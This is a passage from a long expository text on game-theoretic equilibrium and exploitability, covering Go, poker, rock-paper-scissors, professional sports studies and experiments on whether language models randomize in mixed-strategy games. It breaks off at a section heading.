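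Deeper search makes a Go program harder to exploit. It cut the original adversary's win rate by about a quarter, and with unlimited search and memory a program could in principle play perfectly. But at ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Combining search with adversarial training almost stopped the adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of the program, but it worked much less well against the ninth adversary.

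*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from these results that a program people can beat so reliably shouldn't count as superhuman. That is reasonable if "superhuman" describes a program's worst games. Wang and colleagues use the word for average strength, and by that measure KataGo is far above any human. Both sides agree that KataGo's average strength didn't protect it from a much weaker player who knew its weakness.

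## Profiting from weak opponents without becoming exploitable

KataGo's weaknesses were accidental, but a player can also choose to become exploitable, because a best response often wins much more from weak opponents than equilibrium play does.

In tournaments, those missed winnings can leave a safe player far down the rankings. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, repeated Billings's first rock-paper-scissors contest fifty times, using 24 programs that tried to predict their opponents and one that played the equal mix. The equal mix came 20th out of 25, with an average total of −36. The winner, Iocaine Powder, averaged 4,123 over its 24 matches of 1,000 rounds.

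### Best responses to a model

To earn more than equilibrium play does, a player needs a model of the opponent, which is an estimate of how likely the opponent is to take each action in each situation. In a simple method called fictitious play, the player counts the opponent's past moves, assumes the same frequencies will continue, and plays the best response. Against the 25/60/15 player from earlier, a player using this method soon settles on scissors and earns 0.35 a round. But an opponent who knows the method can do the same counting, predict each move, and win every round.

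People can also become exploitable when they try to exploit an opponent. The online essay *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* describes how its author learned from a chart that people most often open with rock, then challenged a friend. The friend had seen the same chart, expected paper and played scissors.

A model of an opponent can also be wrong when nobody is trying to mislead the modeler. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, observed seven programs playing limit hold'em, typically for 5 million hands each, and computed a best response to a model of each one. Every response beat its intended opponent, but most lost to most of the other programs. The program A60 was so weak that the response designed for it won 2,170 mbb/g. The responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, while an approximate equilibrium strategy beat it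 by 93 mbb/g.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called restricted Nash response, which treats the model as right only part of the time. It works as follows:

1. Build a model of the opponent from past games.
2. Choose a probability p.
3. Set up a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however they like. The player doesn't know which applies.
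4. Find an equilibrium of the modified game and use the player's strategy from it.

If p is 0, this is the original game and the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy. If p is 1, the result is a best response to the model. A player who has studied last year's version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way could set p to 0.75.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the model is an opponent who always plays rock. When the opponent is free to choose, they will pick whatever hurts the player most, so the player's expected payoff in the modified game is

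p × (payoff against rock) + (1 − p) × (worst-case payoff)

The strategy that maximizes this depends on p:

| Value of p | Player's strategy | Profit if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Equal mix | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

A simpler compromise would be to choose at random, before each round, between the equal mix and always playing paper. To keep exploitability to 1/3, the player could choose always playing paper one time in three and the equal mix otherwise, for a profit of 1/3. The strategy in the middle row earns twice as much at the same risk because it includes rock, which protects against scissors.

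For any p above 0, the best strategy in the modified game earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy that is at least as safe. If another such strategy earned more, it would raise the first term of the sum without lowering the second, so the original strategy would not have been the best in the modified game.

Varying p therefore gives a curve of the best possible profit at each level of exploitability. For poker, Johanson and colleagues calculated points on this curve with counterfactual regret minimization, which took less than a day on one processor. The table compares an approximate equilibrium strategy, a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100 mbb/g, and a best response. The last two columns show each response's largest loss to any of the other programs in the experiment. All figures are in mbb/g.

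| Opponent | Equilibrium wins | Restricted response wins | Best response wins | Restricted response's heaviest loss | Best response's heaviest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 23 | 231 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 29 | 557 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 45 | 701 |

Against A80, the restricted response won seven times as much as the equilibrium strategy and never lost more than 29 to another program. However, its exploitability of 100 is for a simplified version of poker, and may be much higher in the full game, as it was for the no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested.

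Johanson and colleagues also tested a player that switched among four restricted responses during a match, favoring those that had earned the most so far. Against two competition programs it had no models of, this player earned more than the equilibrium strategy did. A player that switched among four best responses did poorly against them.

The method needs a lot of data. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009), the opponent was a program whose only flaw was being slightly too aggressive. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the responses more exploitable and less profitable. A person playing 200 hands an hour would need 500 hours to observe that many. The experiment also made both players' cards visible after every hand.

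A million hands of the program playing against itself did not help either. The program never reached some situations in those games, so the model defaulted to predicting that it would always call there. Johanson and Bowling developed a variant, data biased response, which sets p separately for each decision and relies less on the model where there are fewer observations.

### Staking an opponent's gifts

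A restricted response limits how much a player can lose, but the player may still get less than the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without taking that risk. They later disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

Their solution relies on gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff even when the player is using an equilibrium strategy. The player tracks how much it has gained from gifts so far and leaves equilibrium only when that total is enough to cover the worst possible loss.

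The penalty kick from earlier can serve as an example if the same striker and keeper meet repeatedly. The striker's equilibrium strategy is to shoot right one time in three, which scores 66.7% of the time if the keeper dives left or waits and 80% if the keeper dives right. Diving right is therefore a gift of 13.3 percentage points. Against a keeper who always dives right, the best response is to shoot left every time, but this scores only 50% of the time if the keeper dives left. Shooting left therefore risks 16.7 points, so the striker must wait for two gifts:

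| Kick | Striker's strategy | Keeper's choice | Chance of a goal | Compared with the value | Account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equilibrium | Dives right | 80% | +13.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | Equilibrium | Dives right | 80% | +13.3 | 26.7 |
| 3 | Always left | Dives left | 50% | −16.7 | 10.0 |

The keeper was setting a trap here and sprang it on the third kick, but still lost more than the trap gained. The three scoring chances add up to 210%, while equilibrium play guarantees 200%, and the 10-point difference remains in the account. If the keeper had dived right again, the third kick would have been a certain goal and the account would have risen to 60.

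The striker could also have taken a smaller risk sooner. After the first gift, shooting left 93% of the time would have risked only the 13.3 points in the account and scored 96% of the time against another dive to the right.

The same reasoning works in any two-player zero-sum game. The player's total expected payoff is at least the game's value times the number of rounds, plus the expected amount left in the account. The player never risks more than the account holds, so the account can't fall below zero and the total can't fall below what equilibrium play guarantees. In poker the player doesn't see the opponent's whole strategy, so the calculation Jeary and Turrini describe assumes that the unseen part was as damaging to the player as possible, given the opponent's visible actions and cards.

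The account must exclude luck. The striker adds the extra chance of scoring that the keeper's dive created, whether or not the ball goes in. A player who gambled lucky winnings could average less than the value of the game, because luck averages out to zero and the gambles could lose.

This is why rock-paper-scissors allows no safe exploitation. The equal mix earns exactly zero on average against every gesture, so a player using it never accumulates gifts that could cover a later risk. Even after an opponent has played rock a hundred times in a row, switching to paper is unsafe because the opponent might switch to scissors.

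A player who accepts a small expected loss can do much more. McCracken and Bowling gave each of the 24 programs in their contest a risk allowance, which limits how far the program can deviate from the equal mix. The allowance starts at 1 point and grows by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It also rises or falls according to how the program's strategy fares against the opponent's actual moves. Over 1,000 rounds, the program can therefore lose about 7.5 points on average to the worst possible opponent.

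This raised the scores of 15 programs significantly and lowered none significantly. One of them, RussRocker4, had been losing to Iocaine Powder by 519 points a match. With the allowance, it lost by 14 and still beat the weakest program by 992. The strongest programs gained almost nothing because they already rarely lost heavily.

### Safety when the equilibrium is unknown

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large games such as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with a lower standard, the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player starts with, and measure the player's accumulated gains against it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) adopts a similar standard, called adaptation safety, which requires that adapting to an opponent doesn't make the player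 more exploitable.

These standards are easier to meet but guarantee less. A program could satisfy them even if a best response could beat it by 3,000 mbb/g. Jeary and Turrini's method also requires knowing the starting strategy's worst-case payoff, which is infeasible to compute exactly for full no-limit hold'em.

### StratFormer

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a neural network to model and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with a six-card deck. The network can take in the history of about 375 hands at once, including how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in different kinds of situation.

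In the first of two training phases, the program played an equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict its opponents' actions. In the second, the network learned to imitate a mix of the best response to each opponent and equilibrium play. The weight on equilibrium play was 35% for an equilibrium opponent and fell to zero for opponents with an exploitability of 400 mbb/g or more.

The 50 training opponents were scripted players with various biases, such as raising or folding too often. Caen and colleagues then tested StratFormer on 12 new opponents of the same kinds, playing three runs of 3,000 hands against each. An equilibrium strategy played the same deals for comparison. These are some of the results, in mbb/g:

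| Opponent | Opponent's exploitability | StratFormer | Equilibrium | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often | 1,260 | +839 | +18 | +821 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 600 | +220 | +27 | +193 |
| Calls somewhat too often | 230 | −165 | +6 | −171 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | −86 | −37 | −50 |

Against the 12 biased opponents, StratFormer earned 106 more on average than the equilibrium strategy. The opponent in the first row accounts for about two thirds of this gain, and the average gain against the other 11 is 41. StratFormer lost money to the player who called somewhat too often, probably because it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded.

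Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it lost only 50 more to an equilibrium opponent. This is weak evidence because even a badly exploitable player can do well against an equilibrium opponent. They didn't report how much a best response to StratFormer would win.

The design of the test opponents also shows that StratFormer must have taken risks. Each opponent was an equilibrium strategy with changed action frequencies, but only in situations where it already randomized. The opponents therefore used equilibrium actions in the wrong proportions, which loses nothing against an equilibrium player. The results fit this, since the equilibrium strategy earned between −47 and +41 against the 12 opponents, about what luck would produce.

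These opponents therefore gave essentially no gifts, even though some were highly exploitable. As in rock-paper-scissors, any strategy that profits from such an opponent must itself be exploitable. So StratFormer must have been exploitable when it won 839 from the player who raised too often, but the experiment doesn't show how exploitable it was.

Scripted opponents also never change their behavior. A real opponent could raise wildly for 375 hands, let StratFormer adjust, and then play a best response to the adjusted strategy. The tests don't show how StratFormer would perform against people, whose mistakes may not resemble any of the scripted biases. Caen and colleagues propose testing it against people and against opponents who change strategy during a match.

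### Expected opponents

In the restricted Nash example, the player uses the equal mix when p is below 1/3 and always plays paper when p is above 2/3. The player's skill is the same in both cases, and only their estimate of how likely the opponent is to follow the model changes. So a capable agent has good reason to play an unexploitable strategy when it expects strong or unfamiliar opponents, but an exploitable one when it expects weak opponents whose habits it knows.

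Competition rules can have the same effect. The Annual Computer Poker Competition had a "bankroll" event, which ranked programs by total winnings. Johanson and Bowling report that in two successive years, the winner lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest ones to finish first. A designer who wanted to win that event should not have aimed only for low exploitability.

Greater ability can therefore move an agent toward equilibrium or away from it. An agent that models its opponents better can profit more from leaving equilibrium. But if its opponents improve too, they make fewer mistakes and set better traps, so leaving equilibrium becomes less profitable and riskier. Modelling has so far brought modest gains in games with hidden information, and Ganzfried (2025) judges its effectiveness there "quite limited" in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*.

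An agent can deviate from equilibrium without being exploitable over a whole match. The striker's third kick was exploitable on its own, but the plan for all three kicks guaranteed at least the value of the game. To distinguish such a plan from a reckless one, a tester would need to play the agent for long enough to feign a weakness and then exploit the agent's response.

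## Whether skilled people play closer to equilibrium

Researchers can test whether skill brings people closer to equilibrium by comparing professional athletes with participants in game theory experiments. The athletes have spent years in contests where opponents exploit predictable play, while most of the participants have never seen the game before. Most of the evidence comes from games in which both players have to randomize, such as the serve in tennis.

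### Equal success and no pattern

Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), treat each point in tennis as a small zero-sum game. The server aims left or right, and the receiver prepares for one side or the other. In their example, the server has these chances of winning the point:

| | Receiver prepares for left | Receiver prepares for right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
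| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver prepares for a left serve two thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points whether serving left or right. If the receiver prepared for each side equally often, the server would win 68.5% of points by serving left and 61% by serving right, and could win more points by always serving left.

At equilibrium, therefore, all the actions a player uses should succeed equally often, and the player's choices should follow no pattern over time. In tennis, the first prediction tests the receiver, because the server's success rates are equal only if the receiver mixes correctly, while the second tests the server, who is responsible for any pattern in the serves. A server who alternated between left and right might have equal success rates until the receiver noticed.

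### Inexperienced players

In 1987 Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. Each player secretly chose a joker or one of three number cards. The first player won if both chose the joker or if they chose different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time.

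The students chose the joker 39% of the time overall, which looks very close to equilibrium. But individual students' rates ranged from 16% to 72% in the data that Walker and Wooders reproduce. Walker and Wooders also tested whether each student won equally often with the joker and with the number cards, counting only differences that would arise by luck less than 5% of the time. They found such differences for 10 of the 50 students, when equilibrium play would have produced two or three.

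Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, had already found strong patterns in the order of the students' choices. Several students' choices depended on their opponents' earlier moves, which suggests that these students were trying to predict their opponents. Brown and Rosenthal found no evidence that the students moved closer to equilibrium with experience.

One possible explanation is that the students wanted to play the equilibrium mix but couldn't produce random sequences. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, tested this by measuring the probabilities players intended to use in O'Neill's game. Those didn't match the equilibrium either, so poor randomizing can't be the whole explanation.

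People can also depart from equilibrium for good reasons. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play several games just once. One of them had these payoffs in cents, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In another version, the 320 was an 80. Like Monica's in the choice of an evening out, the row player's equilibrium strategy depends only on the other player's payoffs, so it is an even split in both versions. In the version with 80, 48% of row players chose the top row. In the version with 320, 96% did. (Researchers have since given this game to language models.)

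These row players chose the top row 96% of the time, which was far from equilibrium but a good choice. The column players chose left 16% of the time, close to their equilibrium probability of 12.5%. Against that, the top row earned an average of 84.8 cents and the bottom row 73.6. Choosing the top row one time in eight would have been safer than the even split that equilibrium requires, since it guarantees an average of 75 cents rather than 60. This is possible because the game isn't zero-sum. A skilled player in this experiment would therefore have had no reason to play the equilibrium strategy.

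### Professional tennis

Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top male players, nearly all major tournament finals. They divided the serves into 40 sets by match, server and side of the court. The table shows how many sets or students failed each test and how many would be expected to fail by chance.

| | Tennis (40 sets of serves) | O'Neill's game (50 students) |
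|---|---|---|
| Unequal success rates | 1 (luck: 2) | 10 (luck: 2.5) |
| Pattern in choices | 5 (luck: 2) | 15 (luck: 2.5) |

The professionals' success rates fit equilibrium, but the players changed direction too often to be random, as people usually do when they try to randomize. Their choices showed less of a pattern than the students' did.

The small sample limits what the first result can show. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver had prepared for each side equally often in their example game, their test would have had only a 58% chance of detecting this. They also chose long matches to get more data, and acknowledged that a match may be long partly because both players are playing close to equilibrium. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* raises a further doubt, reporting that simple rules, based on factors such as the previous serve and whether it worked, may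 explain the choices of a significant number of top players.

*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) largely avoids the sample-size problem by using ball-tracking data for 465,262 serves in more than 3,000 matches. On first serves to one side of the court, men won 65.0% of points when serving left and 64.7% when serving right. The study found no sign that men's success rates differed by serve direction. In simulations with a similar amount of data, its test had an 85% chance of detecting receivers who prepared for left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%, an error that lowers the receiver's win rate by about a third of a percentage point.

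Women came less close to equilibrium, though still much closer than O'Neill's students. The test includes a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success rates in 45% of runs for women's first serves and in every run for O'Neill's students, even though the students made only 5,250 choices and the women hit more than 110,000 first serves.

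Gauriot and colleagues split the receivers by world ranking to look for an effect of skill. Among women, success rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver was ranked 17th or better, but clearly unequal for lower-ranked receivers. Among men, success rates were consistent with equilibrium in both groups. The result for women suggests that skill matters, but finding a departure from equilibrium in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two.

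Patterns in the serves allow a more direct comparison. If a player who serves left and right equally often overall has just served right, the next serve should go right half the time in equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that it does so 42% of the time for men and only 34% for women. Better-ranked men were less predictable, with the estimates implying about 49% for the world number one and 39% for a player ranked 64th. Ranking made no difference among women.

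Gauriot and colleagues suggest that selection could explain why men play closer to equilibrium than women. Men serve faster, so a male receiver who is easy to exploit may lose too often to reach the tournaments in the data. A woman with the same weakness can make up for it later in the rally. If this is right, part of the difference between professionals and novices comes from exploitable players dropping out rather than from players learning to fix their weaknesses.

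### Profitable changes by elite servers

Equal success rates overall can hide errors that depend on the score or on earlier serves. A receiver might prepare for left too often at some scores and too rarely at others, and the errors would cancel out in the totals. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body, allowed success to depend on the score and the two previous first serves, and calculated the best way to play a whole service game, in which one player serves every point.

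A small gain on each point becomes a larger gain over a service game. Raising a server's chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%. Anderson and colleagues estimated that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by always choosing the best direction. They found significant gains for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that they studied.

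The gains were smaller for better players. The best strategy raised the server's chance of winning a service game by an average of 26% across all 99 combinations, but by 15% when both players had at some time been ranked first or second in the world. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a server who already wins most games has less room to improve. Measuring ability by games won is also partly circular, because a server who chooses directions badly will win fewer games as a result.

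The size of these gains is doubtful. Anderson and colleagues estimated how well each kind of serve works and then chose the serves that looked best, which favors serves that won more often by luck. To check for this, they varied the estimates at random, but they centered the variations on the same estimates, so the bias remains. A better test would be to choose the strategy from half the matches and score it on the other half. The calculation also assumes that the receiver doesn't adapt. Anderson and colleagues advise professionals against adopting the calculated strategies, because the strategies aren't randomized and receivers would eventually learn them.

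Anderson and colleagues also question whether patterns in serving are mistakes. Repeating a serve may make it easier to hit, or easier to return. If so, the payoffs change from serve to serve, and a player in equilibrium could still serve in a pattern. Noticing the pattern would not necessarily help the receiver.

### Penalty kicks

Soccer penalties resemble the earlier striker and keeper game, and the main studies of them also mostly support equilibrium play. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalties and found that professionals scored about equally often with each choice and that their choices showed no pattern over time. Gauriot and colleagues report that only 2 of the study's 22 kickers had success rates that differed significantly between choices at the 5% level.

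The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of kicks per player. If a kicker takes 15 penalties to each side and has an 80% chance of scoring each one, luck alone will typically produce a difference of about 15 percentage points between the sides, so a test could easily miss a smaller but still serious mistake. Kickers also face different keepers from one penalty to the next, so a kicker could choose badly against each keeper and still have similar overall success rates on both sides.

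Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose had even less data per player in their 2002 study of 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues, so they worked out which predictions should still hold when data from different players are combined, as Gauriot and colleagues explain. One is that kickers should choose the center more often than keepers do, and they did. But players could satisfy that prediction without using exactly the right probabilities.

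### Baseball and American football

Steven Levitt, one of the researchers in that penalty study, later found clear departures from equilibrium using much more data. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) analyzes more than three million pitches in Major League Baseball and 125,000 plays in the National Football League.

Baseball pitchers mix fast, straight pitches (fastballs) with slower or curving ones. Kovash and Levitt scored the result of each batter's turn from 0 for an out to 5 for a home run. Batters averaged 0.753 when the last pitch was a fastball and 0.620 when it was anything else. Part of this gap exists because pitchers throw more fastballs in situations that favor the batter. But batters still did better against fastballs when Kovash and Levitt compared cases with the same pitcher, batter and count of balls and strikes, so pitchers could have done better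 by throwing fewer fastballs.

In American football, teams gained more by passing than by running, so they should have passed more often. They also tended to switch between the two from one play to the next, especially after a play failed. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting such mistakes would be worth about a point a game to a football team and up to two extra wins a season to a baseball team. The benefits would shrink as opponents adjusted.

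The gap between fastballs and other pitches was smallest for the best pitchers. This fits the idea that skill brings players closer to equilibrium, but Kovash and Levitt ranked pitchers by how little batters achieved against them, so the comparison is circular in the same way as the one in tennis. Mistakes are also easier to discover in tennis than in baseball. A tennis player faces the same opponent dozens of times in an afternoon and sees who wins each point, while a pitcher faces many batters and the results of individual pitches vary greatly. Even with large rewards for winning, professionals may fail to notice a small average disadvantage.

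### Professionals in the laboratory

If practice at one sport gave people a general ability to randomize, professionals should also do well at unfamiliar games. *Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) reported that professional soccer players played very close to equilibrium in simple laboratory games, including O'Neill's, while students did not. In O'Neill's game, the professionals used the four cards 39.8%, 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4% of the time, almost exactly the equilibrium frequencies.

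Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, couldn't reproduce this result. They tested students, professional bridge players, players at the World Series of Poker and 32 people from American professional soccer teams. In a game where the equilibrium is for both players to choose a red card 67% of the time, students chose red 61% of the time and poker players only 56%, even though most of the poker players made money from a game that rewards unpredictable play. In O'Neill's game, the share of players whose card frequencies didn't fit equilibrium ranged from 20% to 45% across the groups, compared with about 5% for Palacios-Huerta and Volij's professionals.

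The poker players might have departed from equilibrium because they expected their opponents to make mistakes. To test this, Levitt and colleagues had 21 poker players face a computer that began with the equilibrium strategy and then, as the players had been warned, tried to predict and exploit their choices. The players still didn't play the equilibrium mix, but they won 49.6% of rounds in the red-card game and 48.5% in O'Neill's, only slightly less than the 50% that perfect play would have won on average across the two roles. A better program might have beaten them more often, so these results give only a lower limit on how exploitable the players were.

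Another 13 poker players faced a weak computer opponent that chose every card equally often. They exploited it in O'Neill's game, winning 57.5% of rounds when the best response would have won 62.5%. In the red-card game they hardly exploited it at all, winning only 50.9%.

Levitt and colleagues' study differed from the other laboratory study in using fewer rounds, testing soccer players in their locker rooms and having them play against teammates. The soccer players may also have had little practice at randomizing. When asked about penalties, 44% said they always did the same thing, such as kicking left, and Levitt and colleagues point out that few professionals ever take a penalty in a match. Poker players have more practice, but they can use their cards to do some of the randomizing. For example, a player who decides in advance to bluff with certain weak hands doesn't have to invent a random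 sequence.

Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalyzed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data and found that professionals who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second half. Because these errors canceled out, their totals were close to equilibrium more reliably than if they had chosen each card at random. An opponent could in principle exploit such corrections. Together with the failed replication, this makes it doubtful that professionals carry an ability to play equilibrium from their sport into the laboratory.

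### Reasoning ability

Studies of professionals can't separate general ability from practice, because professionals have had far more practice than any comparison group. Gill and Prowse's *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016) avoids this problem by giving students a reasoning test and then having them all play the same unfamiliar game. In each of ten rounds, three players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and the one closest to 70% of the average wins a prize. Everyone wants to be somewhat below the average, so the only equilibrium is for all three to choose 0.

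Students with higher test scores chose numbers closer to 0, reached equilibrium more often and earned more. They also adjusted their play to their opponents' ability, while students with lower scores did not. This is better evidence than the sports studies provide that general reasoning ability helps people reach equilibrium, at least when they can work it out step by step and see the results of each round. But the equilibrium is a pure strategy, so the experiment doesn't test whether more able people are better at randomizing.

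Choosing the equilibrium number is also not always the best way to win. If the other two players choose 50 and 30, a player who chooses 0 makes the target 18.7 and loses to the player who chose 30. A player who expected those numbers could win by choosing 25. In this game, able players approach 0 largely because they expect their opponents' numbers to fall. If their opponents kept choosing high numbers, they would do better to stay above 0.

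## Whether more capable language models play closer to equilibrium

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including plenty of game theory, so unlike most people in laboratory experiments, they can usually work out a small game's equilibrium. But they may still fail to play it. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that knows the equilibrium mix also has to decide to play it and then produce gestures that an opponent can't predict, and it can fail at either step.

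### Choosing a mix in matching pennies

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models the kind of game in which 96% of people chose the row containing a large prize. The row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and multiplied all the payoffs by a hypothetical $10, $100 or $1,000. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because k doesn't affect the column player's payoffs. The column player chooses Left with probability 1/k.

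The instructions described a single round against another participant and didn't mention equilibrium or randomizing. Foster asked a model each version of the question in 10 or 40 separate conversations, so a model that randomized would have given different answers. When k was 8 and the models reasoned in writing before answering, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time.

When k was 2, all six models chose Top about half the time overall, but they weren't mixing. Gemma 4, for example, chose whichever action the question listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Top came first in half of the questions, so Gemma 4 chose it exactly 50% of the time.

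Foster read the reasoning in 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 45 of them worked out the equilibrium correctly. Every one then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

This isn't obviously a mistake in a game played once. Top and Bottom earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, and nothing in the question suggested that the opponent could predict the model's choice. Top can even be the better action, depending on the opponent. With k at 8, Haiku chose Left 17% of the time as the column player, so Top would earn an average of 2.17 against it and Bottom 1.83. Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose Left, so Top would earn 1 against it and Bottom 2.

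But a language model rarely plays only once. Many people can use the same model, and an opponent can ask a copy of it the same question before playing.

### How quickly an opponent profits

To estimate what such an opponent could earn, Foster split the replies to each question in half, used one half to choose the opponent's best action, and scored that action against the other half. Against the three commercial models, the opponent saw only five replies and earned between 16% and 26% more than its equilibrium payoff.

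Even a single reply would often be enough, because when k was 8, two replies from the same model to the same question agreed at least 90% of the time for every row player.

The opponent gained the most against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, at 56%. As the column player, Nemotron nearly always chose the action listed first, which was Left in half of the questions. When k is 8, an opponent who knows Nemotron will choose Left can play Top and earn 8, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium.

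These gains don't measure exploitability in the sense used for zero-sum games. The two players' payoffs add up to a constant only when k is 2, so in the other versions an opponent's extra profit isn't necessarily the model's loss.

### Adding a source of randomness

Foster then repeated the experiment but gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models chose whether to use it and what to do with the number. The first three columns of figures below are for the row player when k is 8. The last two show the opponent's average gain across both roles and all versions of the game.

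| Model | Used the tool | Chose Top without tool | Chose Top with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 26% | −2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 97.5% | 58.3% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 16% | 7% |
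| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24% | 11% |

Haiku came close to equilibrium in both roles when it had the tool. The opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but this result is based on few replies. An opponent who knew the exact probabilities might still gain up to 14% against Haiku and 19% against Luna.

Gemma 4 could use the tool, and did so in 98% of its decisions when k was 2. When k was 8, it had a reason to prefer Top and hardly ever used the tool to get a number. Nemotron used the tool almost every time, but often with the wrong probabilities. As the column player with k at 8, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

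Haiku, Luna and Gemini Flash were not their makers' strongest models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strongest ones would use the tool more often or choose better probabilities.

### Carrying out a known mix

In a separate task, Foster removed the opponent and the payoffs and told the models which probabilities to use. For example, a question might ask for one letter with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4. Across the questions with unequal probabilities, a player following the instructions would have chosen the less likely letter about 166 times in 960. Without the tool, Haiku and Gemini never chose it and Luna chose it 6 times. With the tool, the three models chose it 179, 168 and 178 times.

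The tool almost completely fixed the models' difficulty in carrying out a mix they had been given, but it helped less in matching pennies, where they had to choose the mix themselves.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same weakness in eight earlier models. Asked to answer "1" 49% of the time and "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed when its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, was raised to the maximum.

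Yang and Zhang also tried a zero-sum version of matching pennies. The matching player wins or loses $1.50 when choosing heads and $1 when choosing tails. In equilibrium this player chooses heads 40% of the time and breaks even on average. Yang and Zhang report that the five models they tested could work out the equilibrium mix but didn't play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 almost always chose whichever action should have been more likely. In this game that action is tails, and a player who always chooses it loses $1 a game to an opponent who expects it.

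When Yang and Zhang presented a similar problem as a business decision, the models were much less likely to look for an equilibrium. A start-up chooses between a luxury and an affordable product, and a larger rival tries to match its choice. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. Choosing luxury 60% of the time guarantees an average of $6 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead recommended luxury, reasoning that the rival would expect the start-up to pursue the $15 million and would block it by choosing affordable too. A rival that anticipated this reasoning would also choose luxury and leave the start-up with nothing.

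Showing the models their own previous choices didn't solve the problem either. Foster had them make ten choices in a row, each supposed to be a fair coin toss, while they could see their earlier choices. Five of the six models chose each letter close to 50% of the time overall, but they switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would have predicted at least 80% of their choices after the first. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coins would do this in about 12 of 48.

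### Making randomness from text

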